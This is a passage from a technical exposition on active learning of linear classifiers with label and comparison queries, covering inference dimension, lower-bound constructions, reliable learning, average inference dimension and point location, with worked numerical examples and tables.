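The bracket equals 1 when j = i and is at most −1 otherwise. So g_0 is negative at every point, and each of the other functions is positive at exactly one. For n = 3 the values are:

| Function | Point 1 | Point 2 | Point 3 |
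|---|---|---|---|
| g_0 | −10 | −700 | −17,000 |
| g_1 | 10 | −100 | −7,000 |
| g_2 | −10 | 100 | −1,000 |
| g_3 | −70 | −100 | 1,000 |

Suppose the expert answers according to g_0 and the learner has asked everything it can about points 1 and 3. It has learned that both are negative and that point 1 scores higher. The answers would be the same under g_2, which is positive at point 2, so the learner can distinguish the two functions only by asking a question that involves point 2.

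The same thing happens for every n. From one point to the next, the bracket can shrink in size by a factor of at most 7 (from −7 to −1, just before j reaches i). Any M above 7 therefore makes the size of the score grow with j, whatever i is. Away from point i all the scores are negative, so the point with the lower number always scores higher, under g_0 and g_i alike. (The lemma in Kane and colleagues' paper prints the signs the other way round. Multiplying every function by −1 gives that version.)

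To turn these functions into halfspaces, expand the bracket:

1 − 2(j − i)² = (1 − 2i²) + 4i·j − 2·j².

Let point j be x_j = M^j (1, j, j²), and let the weights be w_i = (1 − 2i², 4i, −2), with offset 0. Then w_i·x_j = g_i(j). For example, g_2 has weights (−7, 8, −2). At x_3 = (1000, 3000, 9000) it equals −7,000 + 24,000 − 18,000 = −1,000, as in the table.

Since n can be as large as we like, the inference dimension of halfspaces in three dimensions is infinite. The same example works in higher dimensions if we set the extra coordinates to zero. By the general lower bounds, a learner needs at least n/2 questions to label this set, and on the order of 1/ε in the worst case if it is allowed a few errors.

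The labels themselves are no harder to learn here than in the plane. The boundary passes through the origin, so a point's label depends only on its direction, and dividing x_j by M^j doesn't change it. The shortened points (1, j, j²) lie on a parabola in a plane. If the expert compared the scores of these shortened points, the half-plane algorithm would need only O(log n) questions. Under g_0 the shortened points score −1, −7 and −17, and under g_2 they score −1, 1 and −1, so comparing points 1 and 3 would now help. The factors M^j remove this information because they fix the order of the negative scores in advance. (In a later paper, Kane and colleagues conjecture that questions about suitable multiples of two points would be enough for any pool.)

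The construction needs enormous numbers. With a million points, the coordinates of the last one have about a million digits.

### A wide margin is not enough

The scores in that example are also very unequal, with some points far closer to the boundary than others. The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest point, with the points scaled so that the longest has length 1. Many results in learning theory depend on the margin and not on the number of dimensions. Kane and colleagues show that no such result holds for comparisons in the worst case.

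Their example puts n points in n + 1 dimensions. Point x_j has the entry 1/√2 in coordinate j and in the last coordinate, and zeros elsewhere, so its length is 1. The function f_0 has weight −1/2 on the last coordinate and, only to break ties, a tiny weight of −j/(10n²) on each coordinate j. Every point scores about −0.35 under f_0. The function f_i differs from f_0 only in its weight on coordinate i, which is 1 + i/(10n²). Only x_i has a nonzero entry there, so only its score changes, from about −0.35 to about +0.35.

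The other n − 1 points have the same scores under both functions, so even an expert who gave numerical scores for them would reveal nothing about x_i. In the three-dimensional example, by contrast, three exact scores would determine the weights and therefore every label. As n grows, the margin stays at about 0.3 (Kane and colleagues prove that it is at least 1/8), but the learner still needs at least n/2 questions.

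This example uses a new dimension for every point. If the dimension instead stays fixed as the pool grows, either a margin or a limit on the size of the coordinates restores the saving.

### Points with short coordinates

Kane and colleagues prove that if every coordinate is a whole number from 0 to N, the inference dimension k is at most 16d log(4Nd).

Their proof takes k points, of which at least m = k/2 have the same label, say positive. They list m of these points in order of score, with x_1 the lowest, and write Δ_i = x_{i+1} − x_i for the step from each point to the next. None of the m − 1 steps lowers the score.

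Now choose any subset of the steps and add them up. There are 2^(m−1) subsets, but each sum is a list of d whole numbers between −mN and mN, so there are at most (2mN + 1)^d possible sums. If

2^(m−1) > (2mN + 1)^d,

two different subsets A and B must have the same sum. Let p be the largest number that belongs to only one of them, say B. Subtracting the two sums gives

α_1Δ_1 + … + α_pΔ_p = 0,

where α_i is 1 if i is only in A, −1 if it is only in B and 0 otherwise. In particular, α_p = −1. The steps Δ_1 to Δ_p add up to x_{p+1} − x_1, so adding them to both sides gives

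x_{p+1} − x_1 = (1 + α_1)Δ_1 + … + (1 + α_{p−1})Δ_{p−1}.

The step Δ_p no longer appears, and the remaining coefficients are 0, 1 or 2. So x_{p+1} equals x_1 plus steps that never lower the score and involve only the points x_1 to x_p. The answers about those points therefore prove that x_{p+1} is positive. Any offset cancels in the differences, so the proof also holds for boundaries that do not pass through the origin.

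As a small example, we consider the corners of a square and let f(x, y) = x + 2y + 1. In order of score, the corners are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the steps between them are (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (1, 0). The first and third steps are equal, so we can take A = {1} and B = {3}. The formula gives (1, 1) − (0, 0) = 2(1, 0) + (−1, 1), and (1, 1) must be positive.

In the bad set above, N grows exponentially with the number of points, so there are far more possible sums than subsets. The set also shows that k must grow with log N. With M = 8, the coordinates of n bad points reach 8^n n², so a given N allows roughly (log N)/3 bad points in three dimensions. The upper bound has the same dependence on N, with a larger constant.

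64-bit whole numbers allow 18 points of this kind, so the inference dimension is at least 19. The inequality in the proof gives an upper bound of 440, while the simplified formula gives about 3,200. With the later paper's improved method, which uses smaller rounds and faster sorting, a learner can label a million points with 64-bit whole-number coordinates using at most 54,000 questions on average. Floating-point numbers allow several hundred bad points because they store an exponent.

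Comparisons save more queries when points have few nonzero coordinates. In the later paper, Kane and colleagues show that if the absolute values of each point's coordinates add up to at most w, then k grows at most like d log w. They apply this to 3-SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three of d given numbers add up to 0. Each point has three coordinates equal to 1 and the rest 0, and its label gives the sign of the sum of the corresponding three numbers. Labels alone require on the order of d² queries, and adding comparisons reduces this to at most on the order of d log² d.

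### Scores that are not too unequal

If the coordinates can be any real numbers, limiting how unequal the scores are also restores the saving. Kane and colleagues define the minimal ratio of a function f as the smallest value of |f| on the pool divided by the largest. They prove that the inference dimension k is at most 10d log(d + 1) log(2/η) when every function in the class has a minimal ratio of at least η.

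For boundaries through the origin, η is at least as large as the margin, and it can be much larger. Suppose the points are the d unit vectors along the axes and the weights alternate between 1/√d and −1/√d. All the scores then have the same absolute value, so η = 1, but the margin is 1/√d, which is 0.01 in 10,000 dimensions.

A minimal ratio gives the learner some slack. Order m positive points by score and define the steps Δ_i as before. Suppose that another point x satisfies

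x − x_1 = α_1Δ_1 + … + α_{m−1}Δ_{m−1}, with every α_i at least −η.

All the steps together raise the score by f(x_m) − f(x_1), so the negative coefficients can lower it by at most η times that amount, which is less than η·f(x_m). But x_1 has a score of at least η·f(x_m), so x must be positive. Small negative coefficients are therefore harmless, and the learner no longer needs two sums of steps that match exactly, only two that are close.

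To show that some pair is close, Kane and colleagues compare volumes. Let C be the convex hull of the vectors x_j − x_1 and their negatives. For each of the 2^(m−1) subsets of the steps, take the sum and place around it a copy of C shrunk by the factor s = η/10. All the sums lie inside C enlarged m times. This is because neighbouring steps in a subset merge into a single difference between two points, which lies in 2C, and there are at most m/2 such differences. The shrunken copies therefore all lie inside C enlarged m + s times. If

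2^(m−1) > (1 + 10m/η)^d,

their total volume is larger than the volume of the region that contains them, so two copies overlap.

A point in the overlap gives two equal sums of steps, in which each coefficient is within s of 0 or 1. Subtract the sums and let p be the last step on which the two subsets differ, with signs chosen so that its coefficient is close to −1. As before, the aim is to infer the label of x_{p+1}. Some later steps may now have small coefficients, so x_{p+1} can appear in both Δ_p and Δ_{p+1}. Adding a suitable multiple of x_{p+1} − x_1 to both sides makes those two coefficients equal, and x_{p+1} then cancels from the right-hand side. The multiple is at least 1 − 4s, and the coefficients on the right are at least −6s. Dividing by the multiple leaves coefficients of at least −η, which is what the argument about slack requires. (The printed proof uses a smaller body C and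 the factor η/6, but the sums don't always fit inside multiples of that body. The correction leaves the stated bound on k intact.)

The bound depends only weakly on η. In ten dimensions, the inequality gives k ≤ 352 when η = 0.01 and k ≤ 634 when η = 10⁻⁶. For a million points, the improved method needs at most about 46,000 questions in the first case and 80,000 in the second. If the pool is a random sample with no gap around the boundary, η typically shrinks roughly like 1/n, which would add another factor of log n.

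The two lower-bound examples show that the bound must depend on both d and η. In the wide-margin example, k is at least d even though η is close to 1. In the three-dimensional example, k has to grow in proportion to log(1/η).

The learner can check the size of the coordinates before asking anything, but η depends on the hidden function. The learner must know a lower bound on η, because its inferences rely on one. Suppose the points are 0.5, 1 and 2 on a line and f(x) = x − 0.9. The learner finds that 1 and 2 are positive and that 2 scores higher. If it wrongly assumes that η is at least 1/2, it concludes that f(1) is at least half of f(2), which forces the offset to be nonnegative and makes 0.5 positive. The true score of 0.5 is −0.4. Overestimating η can therefore make a supposedly reliable learner give wrong labels, while underestimating it only makes the learner ask more questions.

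### The corners of a cube

Kane and colleagues illustrate the coordinate bound with the hypercube {0,1}^d, whose 2^d corners represent all the items described by d yes/no features. A hyperplane can separate any single corner from the rest, so with labels alone the learner may have to ask about every corner. With comparisons, k grows at most like d log d, and the original theorem's bound on the number of questions grows like d² log² d.

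For particular values of d, the constants matter a great deal. Setting N = 1 in the pigeonhole proof gives the condition

2^(k/2) > 2(k + 1)^d.

The smallest even k that satisfies it is 340 for d = 20 and 550 for d = 30. Putting these into the original theorem's bound, 2·q(4k)·log n, gives the third row below. The next two rows use the later paper's improvements.

| | d = 20 | d = 30 |
|---|---|---|
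| Corners, and labels needed in the worst case | 1.05 million | 1.07 billion |
| Bound on k | 340 | 550 |
| Questions, original theorem | 620,000 | 1.6 million |
| Questions, rounds of 2k points | 142,000 | 366,000 |
| The same with Fredman's sorting | 49,000 | 119,000 |
| Approximate floor for any yes/no questions | 340 | 793 |

For d = 20, the original theorem guarantees a saving of only about 40%. For d = 19 or less, its bound exceeds the number of corners, so it guarantees no saving. Going from d = 20 to d = 30 multiplies the number of corners by 1,024 but the bound by less than three, so at d = 30 the bound is about one question for every 670 corners. The improved method guarantees a saving from d = 15 upward.

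The simplified formula for k is far too loose at these sizes. With 16d log(4d) in place of 340, the original theorem's bound for d = 20 is 4.5 million questions, more than four times the number of corners. Ignoring the constants and reading d² log² d as a number of questions would give about 7,500, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that figure.

The floor in the last row comes from counting the labelings of the cube's corners that halfspaces can produce. The exact formula for the plane and its higher-dimensional versions doesn't apply, because the corners aren't in general position. *Boolean threshold functions, neuron capacity, and memory retrieval* (Xie, 2026) proves that the base-2 logarithm of the number of labelings approaches d² − log(d!) + 1 as d grows. The true values at d = 20 and d = 30 may be somewhat lower than this formula gives. An older bound by Yajima and Ibaraki, cited by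 Xie, holds for every d ≥ 6 and guarantees at least 198 questions at d = 20 and 443 at d = 30.

The best upper bound in the table is therefore more than a hundred times the lower bound. The upper bound applies to any halfspace, and its proof counts only the inferences that the pigeonhole argument guarantees. A learner that tests every label with a linear program may infer many more and finish sooner. The bounds alone don't determine how many questions a learner would use on a cube of this size.

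Restricting the hidden rule can help more than comparisons do. Black and colleagues apply their result on known directions to rules that use at most s of the d features, each with weight 1 or −1. For d = 20 and s = 2, there are 800 possible directions, so a learner using only labels needs on the order of 800 + log n queries for any pool of n points. The number of directions grows roughly as d^s, so this works only when s is small.

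### Few questions, but perhaps a long computation

Kane and colleagues left open whether a learner could label the whole cube in time polynomial in d. The learner would have to output a rule, such as a list of weights, because writing out all the labels would take too long. A learner that must get every corner right cannot do this unless another famous problem turns out to be easy.

That problem is SUBSET-SUM, which asks whether some of d given whole numbers w_1, …, w_d add up to exactly a target t. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. It is NP-complete, so such an algorithm would also give polynomial-time algorithms for thousands of other problems for which none is known.

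To connect the two problems, let each corner x of the cube represent the subset of numbers w_i for which x_i = 1, and answer the learner's questions according to f(x) = w·x − t. The function f(x) − 1/2 gives the same answer to every comparison, because the offset cancels. It also gives the same labels, except at corners where w·x is exactly t. At those corners f is 0, which counts as positive, while f(x) − 1/2 is negative. If such a corner exists, a learner that never errs must ask for the label of at least one, because no other question distinguishes the two functions.

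We could therefore solve SUBSET-SUM by running the learner and checking whether it ever queries the label of a corner with f(x) = 0. Answering its queries takes only addition and subtraction, so the procedure would run in polynomial time if the learner did. If the learner were randomized, the procedure would be too, but its answer would still always be correct.

In the later paper, Kane and colleagues show that on the order of d² log d labels and comparisons are enough to solve SUBSET-SUM when computing time is free, so the number of questions isn't the obstacle. Friedhelm Meyer auf der Heide had already shown in 1984 that a polynomial number is enough, using on the order of d⁴ log d questions of a more general kind.

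The obstacle also depends on requiring every label to be right. A learner that may mislabel a share ε of the corners needs to label only a random pool of roughly d/ε of them, which takes time polynomial in d and 1/ε. So far, asking different questions has not removed the difficulty of exact labelling. *Active Learning with Simple Questions* (2024) gives a halfspace learner that asks about whole regions and runs in time polynomial in d and the number of points, but the full cube has 2^d points.

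The half-plane learner of Hopkins and colleagues stores only a few points. Another open problem, which they raise, is whether a learner in higher dimensions can also work with bounded memory when the coordinates are short or the margin is large.

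## How much do comparisons save on typical data?

The bad sets in the last section have to be constructed carefully, and a random sample is unlikely to look like them. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins and colleagues work out how many questions a learner needs when the pool is a random sample from a well-behaved distribution. How much comparisons save depends on whether the boundary's offset is known and whether the learner may make mistakes.

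### When labels are enough

If the boundary passes through the origin, labels alone do well on a wide family of distributions. Balcan and Long (2012), in *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions*, proved this for densities of the form e^g(x), where g is a concave function. Gaussians belong to this family, and so do uniform distributions over convex sets. If the data have mean zero and the same variance in every direction, the learner needs on the order of

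(d + log(1/δ) + log log(1/ε)) · log(1/ε)

labels. On the same data, a passive learner needs about (d + log(1/δ))/ε. Choosing the questions therefore replaces 1/ε with log(1/ε) and costs nothing extra in d.

Their learner keeps a guess at the direction of w and queries only points near the guess's boundary. Balcan and Long show that if the guess is off by an angle of at most α, almost all the points it mislabels lie in a band around its boundary, with a width proportional to α. The learner requests labels for about d points in this band and then moves to a nearby direction that fits them. The new guess may still mislabel a small fixed share of the points in the band, say one in twenty. But the band holds only a share of the data proportional to α, so with suitable constants the angle at least halves. Each round uses about d labels however small the angle is, and about log(1/ε) rounds are enough.

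This works because both classes are easy to find. When the boundary passes through the mean of log-concave data, each side has at least 1/e of the probability, or about 37%. If the boundary's offset is unknown, one class may have very little of the probability.

Hopkins and colleagues measure the damage on the unit ball, the solid ball of radius 1, with the data spread evenly over it. A learner that has only labels then needs at least on the order of

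(1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1))

queries. The proof is the earlier argument with arcs on a circle, except that caps of probability 2ε, which a plane can slice off the ball, take the place of the arcs. If only one of many non-overlapping caps is negative, the learner has to search a good part of them.

A cap of small height h has a base of radius about √(2h), so its volume grows like h^((d+1)/2) and the patch of surface it covers grows like h^((d−1)/2). A cap of volume 2ε therefore covers a share of the surface proportional to ε^((d−1)/(d+1)), and the number of caps that fit side by side grows like (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)). The exponent is 1/3 in the plane, 1/2 in three dimensions and 5/6 in eleven, and it approaches 1 as d grows.

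In the plane, this is far better than for the circle. Hopkins and colleagues show that the learner can achieve the exponent 1/3 there by querying equally spaced points on the rim of the disc. Straight lines joining neighboring points separate thin slivers from the rest of the disc. If all the answers agree, the boundary can cut off at most one sliver, which has less than 0.1% of the area when there are 19 points. If the data were confined to the rim, the learner would need roughly a thousand labels for the same error. If the answers differ, the learner can locate the boundary by binary search along two of the arcs.

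### Asking outside the data

These lower bounds cover learners that make up their own points, but only points inside the ball. Points further out can be more informative. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that, on Gaussian data with perfect labels, a learner could ask about points extremely far from the origin. The offset b is negligible there compared with w·x, so about half of such points belong to each class. However, a tiny amount of noise can ruin this strategy, because the expert could be wrong about all of these points without noticeably raising the error on real data.

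The shape of the region matters too. Wang and Dughmi give a rate of log(1/ε) for half-planes on a square when the learner may query any point in it. A square is easier than a disc because it has corners. If all four corners have the same label, so does the whole square. Otherwise, the learner can use binary search along the edges to find where the boundary crosses them.

Diakonikolas and colleagues also show that when the offset is unknown, almost all the extra queries go to finding the rarer class. Given a few random examples from that class, a learner that can make up its own query points needs only about d more queries on Gaussian data, up to powers of log(1/ε). Comparisons offer another way to find the rarer class, using only points from the pool.

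### Comparisons on points that nobody chose

Comparisons alone don't remove the factor 1/ε. Suppose the learner receives k random points from the unit ball, with all their labels and comparisons, but can't choose the points. One possible boundary cuts off a negative cap of probability 2ε. Another is parallel to it but only touches the ball, so every point is positive.

The two scoring functions differ only in their offset, so they give the same answer to every comparison. They also give the same labels unless a sampled point falls in the cap, which happens with probability at most 2kε. If k is at most 1/(8ε), the sample misses the cap with probability at least 3/4, and the learner then can't tell the two cases apart. Whatever labels it gives the points in the cap, it gets at least half the cap wrong in one of the two cases, which is an error of at least ε. If each case is equally likely,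 the learner fails with probability at least 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8.

For an error of 1%, 12 random points are therefore too few for 95% confidence, in any dimension. The number of random points needed grows like 1/ε, though with a small constant. So on the unit ball, a learner that requests labels at chosen points needs a number of points that grows as a power of 1/ε, with an exponent that approaches 1 in high dimensions, while a learner that uses comparisons at random points needs on the order of 1/ε points.

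### First the direction, then the offset

A learner that has comparisons and can also choose its questions needs only about d log(1/ε) of them. Hopkins and colleagues prove this for every log-concave distribution, with an algorithm in two steps:

1. Find the direction of w using comparisons. The answer to a comparison of x and y is the label of x − y under a boundary through the origin, so the learner can run Balcan and Long's method on differences between pool points.
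2. Find the offset using labels. The learner draws on the order of 1/ε new points, sorts them along the direction it has found, and uses binary search to find where the labels change. It repeats this about log(1/δ) times and takes the median.

The first step works because the difference x − y between two points drawn independently from a log-concave distribution also has a log-concave distribution. Swapping x and y reverses the sign of x − y, so a random comparison is equally likely to go either way, however rare one of the classes is. As the guess improves, the learner compares pairs whose scores under the current guess are nearly equal.

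The benefit is clearest when the boundary leaves few points on one side. Suppose the data are standard Gaussian, w has length 1 and f(x) = w·x − 3. Only 0.135% of points are positive, so a learner that asks for the labels of random points needs about 740 on average to find the first positive. Once it knows w, it can sort a pool of 10,000 points by w·x without further queries. About 13 of them are positive, all at one end, and binary search finds the boundary with about 15 labels.

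The learner knows the direction only approximately. An error of θ in the angle shifts a point's projection by at most about θ times the point's distance from the origin, which can put some points on the wrong side of the cut. Among 1/ε points drawn from a log-concave distribution, the largest shift is typically on the order of θ log(1/ε). The first step therefore has to reach an accuracy of about ε/log(1/ε) instead of ε, which barely changes the number of comparisons.

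The total has the same form as Balcan and Long's bound and nearly matches the lower bound for arbitrary yes/no questions. Only about log(1/ε) log(1/δ) of the questions ask for labels, and this number doesn't depend on d. However, the learner first has to rescale the data so that the variance is the same in every direction. The proof assumes that the learner knows the distribution exactly, unless the data need no rescaling.

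### A learner that is never wrong

The two-step learner can mislabel points near the boundary without any sign that it is unsure. The inference methods in the earlier sections avoid this, and the standard for judging them predates comparison queries. Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, defined a learner that outputs a program with three possible answers: "yes", "no" and "I don't know". The program is reliable if its yes and no answers are always correct. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this condition without seeing any data, so they also required that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the program answer "I don't know" on at most a fraction ε of new points. Later papers call this reliable and probably useful (RPU) learning.

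Rivest and Sloan used it for Boolean rules that a teacher explains one part at a time. In their example, the rule determines who counts as a dependant for income tax. The learner keeps every formula that fits the examples and answers only when they all give the same result. It may output "I don't know" instead of guessing about someone's under-age great-great-great-granddaughter, a case too rare to have come up.

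According to Hopkins and colleagues, researchers mostly abandoned the model in the early 1990s, after Jyrki Kivinen showed that learning even simple classes such as rectangles takes an exponential number of examples. *Active Learning via Perfect Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2012) revived the model under another name and linked it to active learning. The paper showed that active learning needs exponentially fewer labels, as a function of 1/ε, for halfspaces with any offset on mixtures of Gaussians. But Hopkins and colleagues point out that the number of labels grows exponentially with d.

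On the unit ball in d dimensions, the number of labels needed for reliable learning from labels alone grows exponentially with d. If every answer is positive, the learner can label only the convex hull of the queried points, because a plane can separate any point outside the hull from all of them. Even the best choice of n points leaves out a share of the ball proportional to n^(−2/(d−1)), so reducing this share to ε takes on the order of (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) labels. Random points leave out more, about n^(−2/(d+1)), which raises the exponent to (d+1)/2.

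With comparisons, a reliable learner needs only about d/ε random points, or about d log²(1/ε) questions if it can choose which to ask. The table evaluates all these formulas for d = 11. The formulas leave out constants, some logarithmic factors and, in the rows marked with an asterisk, factors that depend only on d. The last two columns therefore show how the counts grow but don't predict how many questions a learner would ask.

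| Learner on the unit ball | Formula | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **May make mistakes** | | | |
| Labels, random points | d/ε | 1,100 | 11 million |
| Labels, chosen points* | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/(d+1)) | 46 | 100,000 |
| Comparisons, random points | at least 1/ε | 100 | 1 million |
| Comparisons, chosen points | d log(1/ε) | 73 | 219 |
| **Never wrong** | | | |
| Labels, random points* | (1/ε)^((d+1)/2) | 10¹² | 10³⁶ |
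| Labels, chosen points* | at least (1/ε)^((d−1)/2) | 10¹⁰ | 10³⁰ |
| Comparisons, random points | d/ε | 1,100 | 11 million |
| Comparisons, chosen points | d log²(1/ε) | 485 | 4,400 |

For a learner that may make mistakes, the formulas show an advantage for comparisons over chosen labels only at errors much smaller than 1%. (The 46 doesn't mean that labels are better at 1%, since the lower bound of about d log(1/ε) applies to them too.) For a reliable learner, comparisons have a very large advantage even at 1%.

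The hidden factors can't close the second gap in high dimensions. An argument that György Elekes published in 1986 gives a bound with no unknown constants. Each queried point defines a smaller ball, whose diameter is the segment from the centre of the unit ball to that point. Together, these smaller balls cover the convex hull of the queried points, and each has at most 2^(−d) of the unit ball's volume. So the learner can infer at most n/2^d of the ball from n labels. Reaching 99% takes at least 2,028 labels in 11 dimensions and more than a billion in 30.

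### How often do random points contain a redundant one?

Halfspaces in three or more dimensions have infinite inference dimension, so the upper bounds for reliable learners need a different measure, average inference dimension. A distribution has average inference dimension g(n) if, for every hidden function f, there is at most a g(n) probability that n random points include none whose label follows from the answers about the others. The name is awkward because people expect a dimension to be a whole number, as objected by a reviewer of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues, who suggested "inference dimension tail bound" instead.

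For example, if four points drawn at random from a disc are all positive, a learner with only labels can infer one of them from the other three only if it lies inside their triangle. The probability that one of the four does is 35/(12π²), so about 70% of the time the learner can't infer any of them. With comparisons, it can always infer one of the four from the others. In the plane, g(n) with comparisons is 0 for all n ≥ 5.

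In higher dimensions g(n) may never reach 0, but it can fall very fast. Hopkins and colleagues prove that

g(n) ≤ 2^(−Ω(n²/(d log d)))

once n is at least on the order of d log² d. (The Ω stands for "at least a constant times".) The distribution has to satisfy two conditions, if necessary after a shift and an invertible linear change of coordinates:

- Concentration: for every α > 0, a random point has length greater than dα with probability at most c₁/α.
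- Anti-concentration: for every α > 0 and every hyperplane, a random point lies within α of the hyperplane with probability at most c₂α.

The constants c₁ and c₂ affect the bound only through their logarithms. The first condition is mild, since any distribution with a finite average length satisfies it for some c₁. All log-concave distributions satisfy both conditions, and so do some with much heavier tails. The second condition excludes data with yes/no features, because half the corners of a cube lie on the hyperplane where the first feature is 0. For those data, the bound for short coordinates applies instead.

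The result is useful because of the square in the exponent. A pool of n points has at most n^k subsets of size k, so the chance that any of them lacks a redundant point is at most n^k · g(k). This is tiny once k exceeds a constant times d log d · log n. The algorithm of Kane and colleagues can then treat the pool as though its inference dimension were k. It takes about log n rounds, each with a multiple of k points, for a total of roughly d log² n questions. If some subset does lack a redundant point, the learner may have to ask about every point in the pool, but this is rare enough to add very little to the average.

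This argument fails with labels alone, because g(k) falls only like 2^(−Θ(k log k)) on uniform data from a convex body. For this decay to outweigh the n^k subsets, k log k must exceed a constant multiple of k log n, so k must grow like a fixed power of n.

### Discarding the nearest and farthest thirds

The proof uses the bound for scores that are not too unequal. Very unequal scores come from points extremely close to the boundary or extremely far from it, and a random sample contains few such points. So Hopkins and colleagues rank the n points by distance from the boundary and discard the nearest third and the farthest third.

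The proof uses a minimal ratio η for which the earlier bound on the inference dimension equals n/3. This η is exponentially small, about 2^(−cn/(d log d)) for some constant c. If the scores in the middle third satisfy this ratio, at least one point there has a label that follows from the others.

The ratio can fail only if a third of all the points lie outside an enormous ball or a third lie in an extremely thin strip around some hyperplane. By the two conditions, the probability that any one point lies outside the ball or in a given strip is about 2^(−c′n/(d log d)), where c′ is another constant. Because the points are independent, the probability for n/3 particular points is this number raised to the power n/3, or about 2^(−c′n²/(3d log d)). There are at most 2^n ways to choose those points, too few to offset such a small probability. Although there are infinitely many hyperplanes, a finite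 net of slightly thicker strips covers all the relevant ones.

The same reviewer's second question concerns a gap in this argument, which is that the bound for unequal scores assumes the learner knows η. Without η, the learner can't rule out a rival halfspace with a much smaller ratio that fits all the answers but disagrees about the supposedly redundant point. The finite net offers a way to close the gap, because it shows that, with high probability, no hyperplane has too many points in its thin strip. If we take the points with the more common label and discard both ends of their order, any rival that fits the answers ranks the remaining points in the same order. It can't give these points tiny scores, since all the points it ranks below them would then also lie in its strip. So the rivals satisfy a similar ratio, with different constants, and the learner doesn't need to know η.

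This also makes the method safer than the minimal-ratio learner of the last section. If the data violate the two conditions, the method may need many more queries, but it still makes no mistakes as long as the expert's answers are correct.

The constants in the proof are large. For d = 10, the stated bound requires 3,459 points in the middle third before the proof can allow for scores that differ by a factor of 512. The whole sample must contain more than 10,000 points, and the learner would have to draw samples like this in every round. The theorem is therefore little help in predicting how many questions a learner would ask on a pool of ordinary size.

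### From the pool to new points

A reliable learner keeps the answers to its queries and labels a new point only if those answers determine its label. It can't pass its labelled pool to a passive learner, because the resulting classifier might be wrong on new points.

Hopkins and colleagues bound how often this fails with the same symmetry argument as before. The chance that the learner can infer the new point's label is at least the share of the pool whose labels it infers without asking. With a large enough pool, the learner infers almost all the labels and asks about only a small fraction of the points, so this share is at least 1 − ε.

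The reviewer also wondered why the paper needs the two-step algorithm, since a reliable learner is already accurate. One reason is that the two-step learner needs fewer questions, about d log(1/ε) compared with about d log²(1/ε) for the reliable learner. Never being wrong therefore takes roughly log(1/ε) times as many questions, which is between 6 and 7 times as many at an error of 1%. However, the reliable learner doesn't have to know the distribution or rescale the data.

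### What the simulations measured

Hopkins and colleagues also ran a practical version of the reliable learner on points drawn uniformly from the unit ball. The learner starts with samples of d + 1 points and doubles the sample size whenever it labels less than half of the remaining points in a round. They averaged the number of queries over 500 trials for each setting.

In three dimensions, with pools of up to 1,024 points, the number of queries grew roughly logarithmically with pool size when comparisons were allowed, and far faster with labels alone. With 256 points, the number of queries with comparisons grew nearly linearly with the number of dimensions. Both results agree with the theory and suggest that the method can save queries on pools much smaller than the proof's constants require.

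The hidden boundaries in these runs were planes that only touch the ball, so every point in the pool had the same label. This is a hard case for a learner that uses only labels, because it has to ask about every corner of the pool's convex hull. In three dimensions, the number of corners grows like the square root of the pool size. The gap might be smaller for boundaries that split the data more evenly. The simulated expert also answered every question correctly, and a single wrong answer can make a learner of this kind infer wrong labels.

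### When an adversary adds points

The results so far assume that all the data are random. In the setting of Edelman and Goel, an adversary adds points to the random stream. Their bound of about T^(2/3) for half-planes uses a specialised measure, but they also prove a general bound that uses the ordinary inference dimension k. Up to logarithmic factors, the expected total of mistakes and charged abstentions over T rounds is at most about

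k · T^(1−1/k).

For each group of k − 1 past points, the learner counts how many complete sets of answers about the group are still possible, given the labels of all the other points. There are at most 2^(k−1) · k! such sets, or 1,920 when k = 5. The learner adds up these counts over all the groups and predicts or abstains by the same rule as for half-planes, with a threshold for how far a label must lower the total. Raising the threshold makes mistakes rarer and abstentions more common, and the bound comes from balancing the two.

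Half-planes have k = 5, which gives T^(4/5). Over a million rounds, this is about 63,000 errors, ignoring the omitted factors, compared with 10,000 for T^(2/3). Edelman and Goel also show that for some classes of VC dimension 1, any learner that doesn't know the distribution must make on the order of √T errors, or about 1,000. With full access to the distribution, an earlier algorithm achieves about d² log T errors.

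The general bound also covers halfspaces in higher dimensions if the coordinates have few bits or the scores are not too unequal, but it weakens quickly as k grows. For 64-bit whole numbers in three dimensions, k is at least 19, so the bound is no better than T^(18/19). That is about 480,000 errors in a million rounds, before multiplying by the factor k.

For unrestricted points in three or more dimensions, k is infinite, so the bound provides no guarantee. Edelman and Goel leave open whether any learner can succeed in this case. The average inference dimension doesn't answer this question, because the adversary can insert the kinds of points that random data almost never contain.

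## Can richer questions about halfspaces work for every set of points?

If a learner can ask only for labels and plain comparisons, some sets of points in three dimensions require at least about half as many questions as there are points. The learner can avoid this for every finite set by weighting the scores it compares or by asking for the labels of points it makes up. Both methods grew out of a geometry problem that computer scientists have studied since the 1980s.

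### A halfspace as a hidden point

The label of x is the sign of w·x. (We can include an offset b by appending 1 to every point and b to w.) Since w and x play the same part in w·x, we can treat w as a hidden point and each known x as a hyperplane, the set of vectors whose inner product with x is 0. The label of x then shows which side of this hyperplane w lies on. The n hyperplanes divide the space into cells, and finding all n labels means finding the cell that contains w, a task called point location.

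For example, let f(x) = x + b, with b unknown, and let the pool be 1, 2 and 3. The label of x is positive exactly when b is at least −x, so labelling the pool means finding where b lies relative to −1, −2 and −3.

A linear decision tree is a strategy for asking questions. Each node holds a vector q, and the learner asks whether w·q is negative, zero or positive, then follows the branch for that answer. The leaf it reaches lists all n labels. The depth of the tree is the largest number of questions on any path. In a label query, q is a pool point, and in a comparison, it is the difference between two pool points. If q can be any vector, the tree uses membership queries about invented points.

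Meyer auf der Heide's 1984 method for SUBSET-SUM solved a special case of point location. Stefan Meiser gave a method for any n hyperplanes in 1993. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020), in *Point Location and Active Learning*, put its depth at the order of d⁵ log n. Ezra and Sharir (2016), in *The Decision Tree Complexity for k-SUM is at most Nearly Quadratic*, improved on this approach. Each round of their method has three steps:

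1. Draw a random sample of the hyperplanes and ask on which side of each one the hidden point lies.
2. Find a simple cell that contains the hidden point and that none of the sampled hyperplanes crosses.
3. Set aside every hyperplane that misses this cell. The whole cell is on one side of it, so its label is known.

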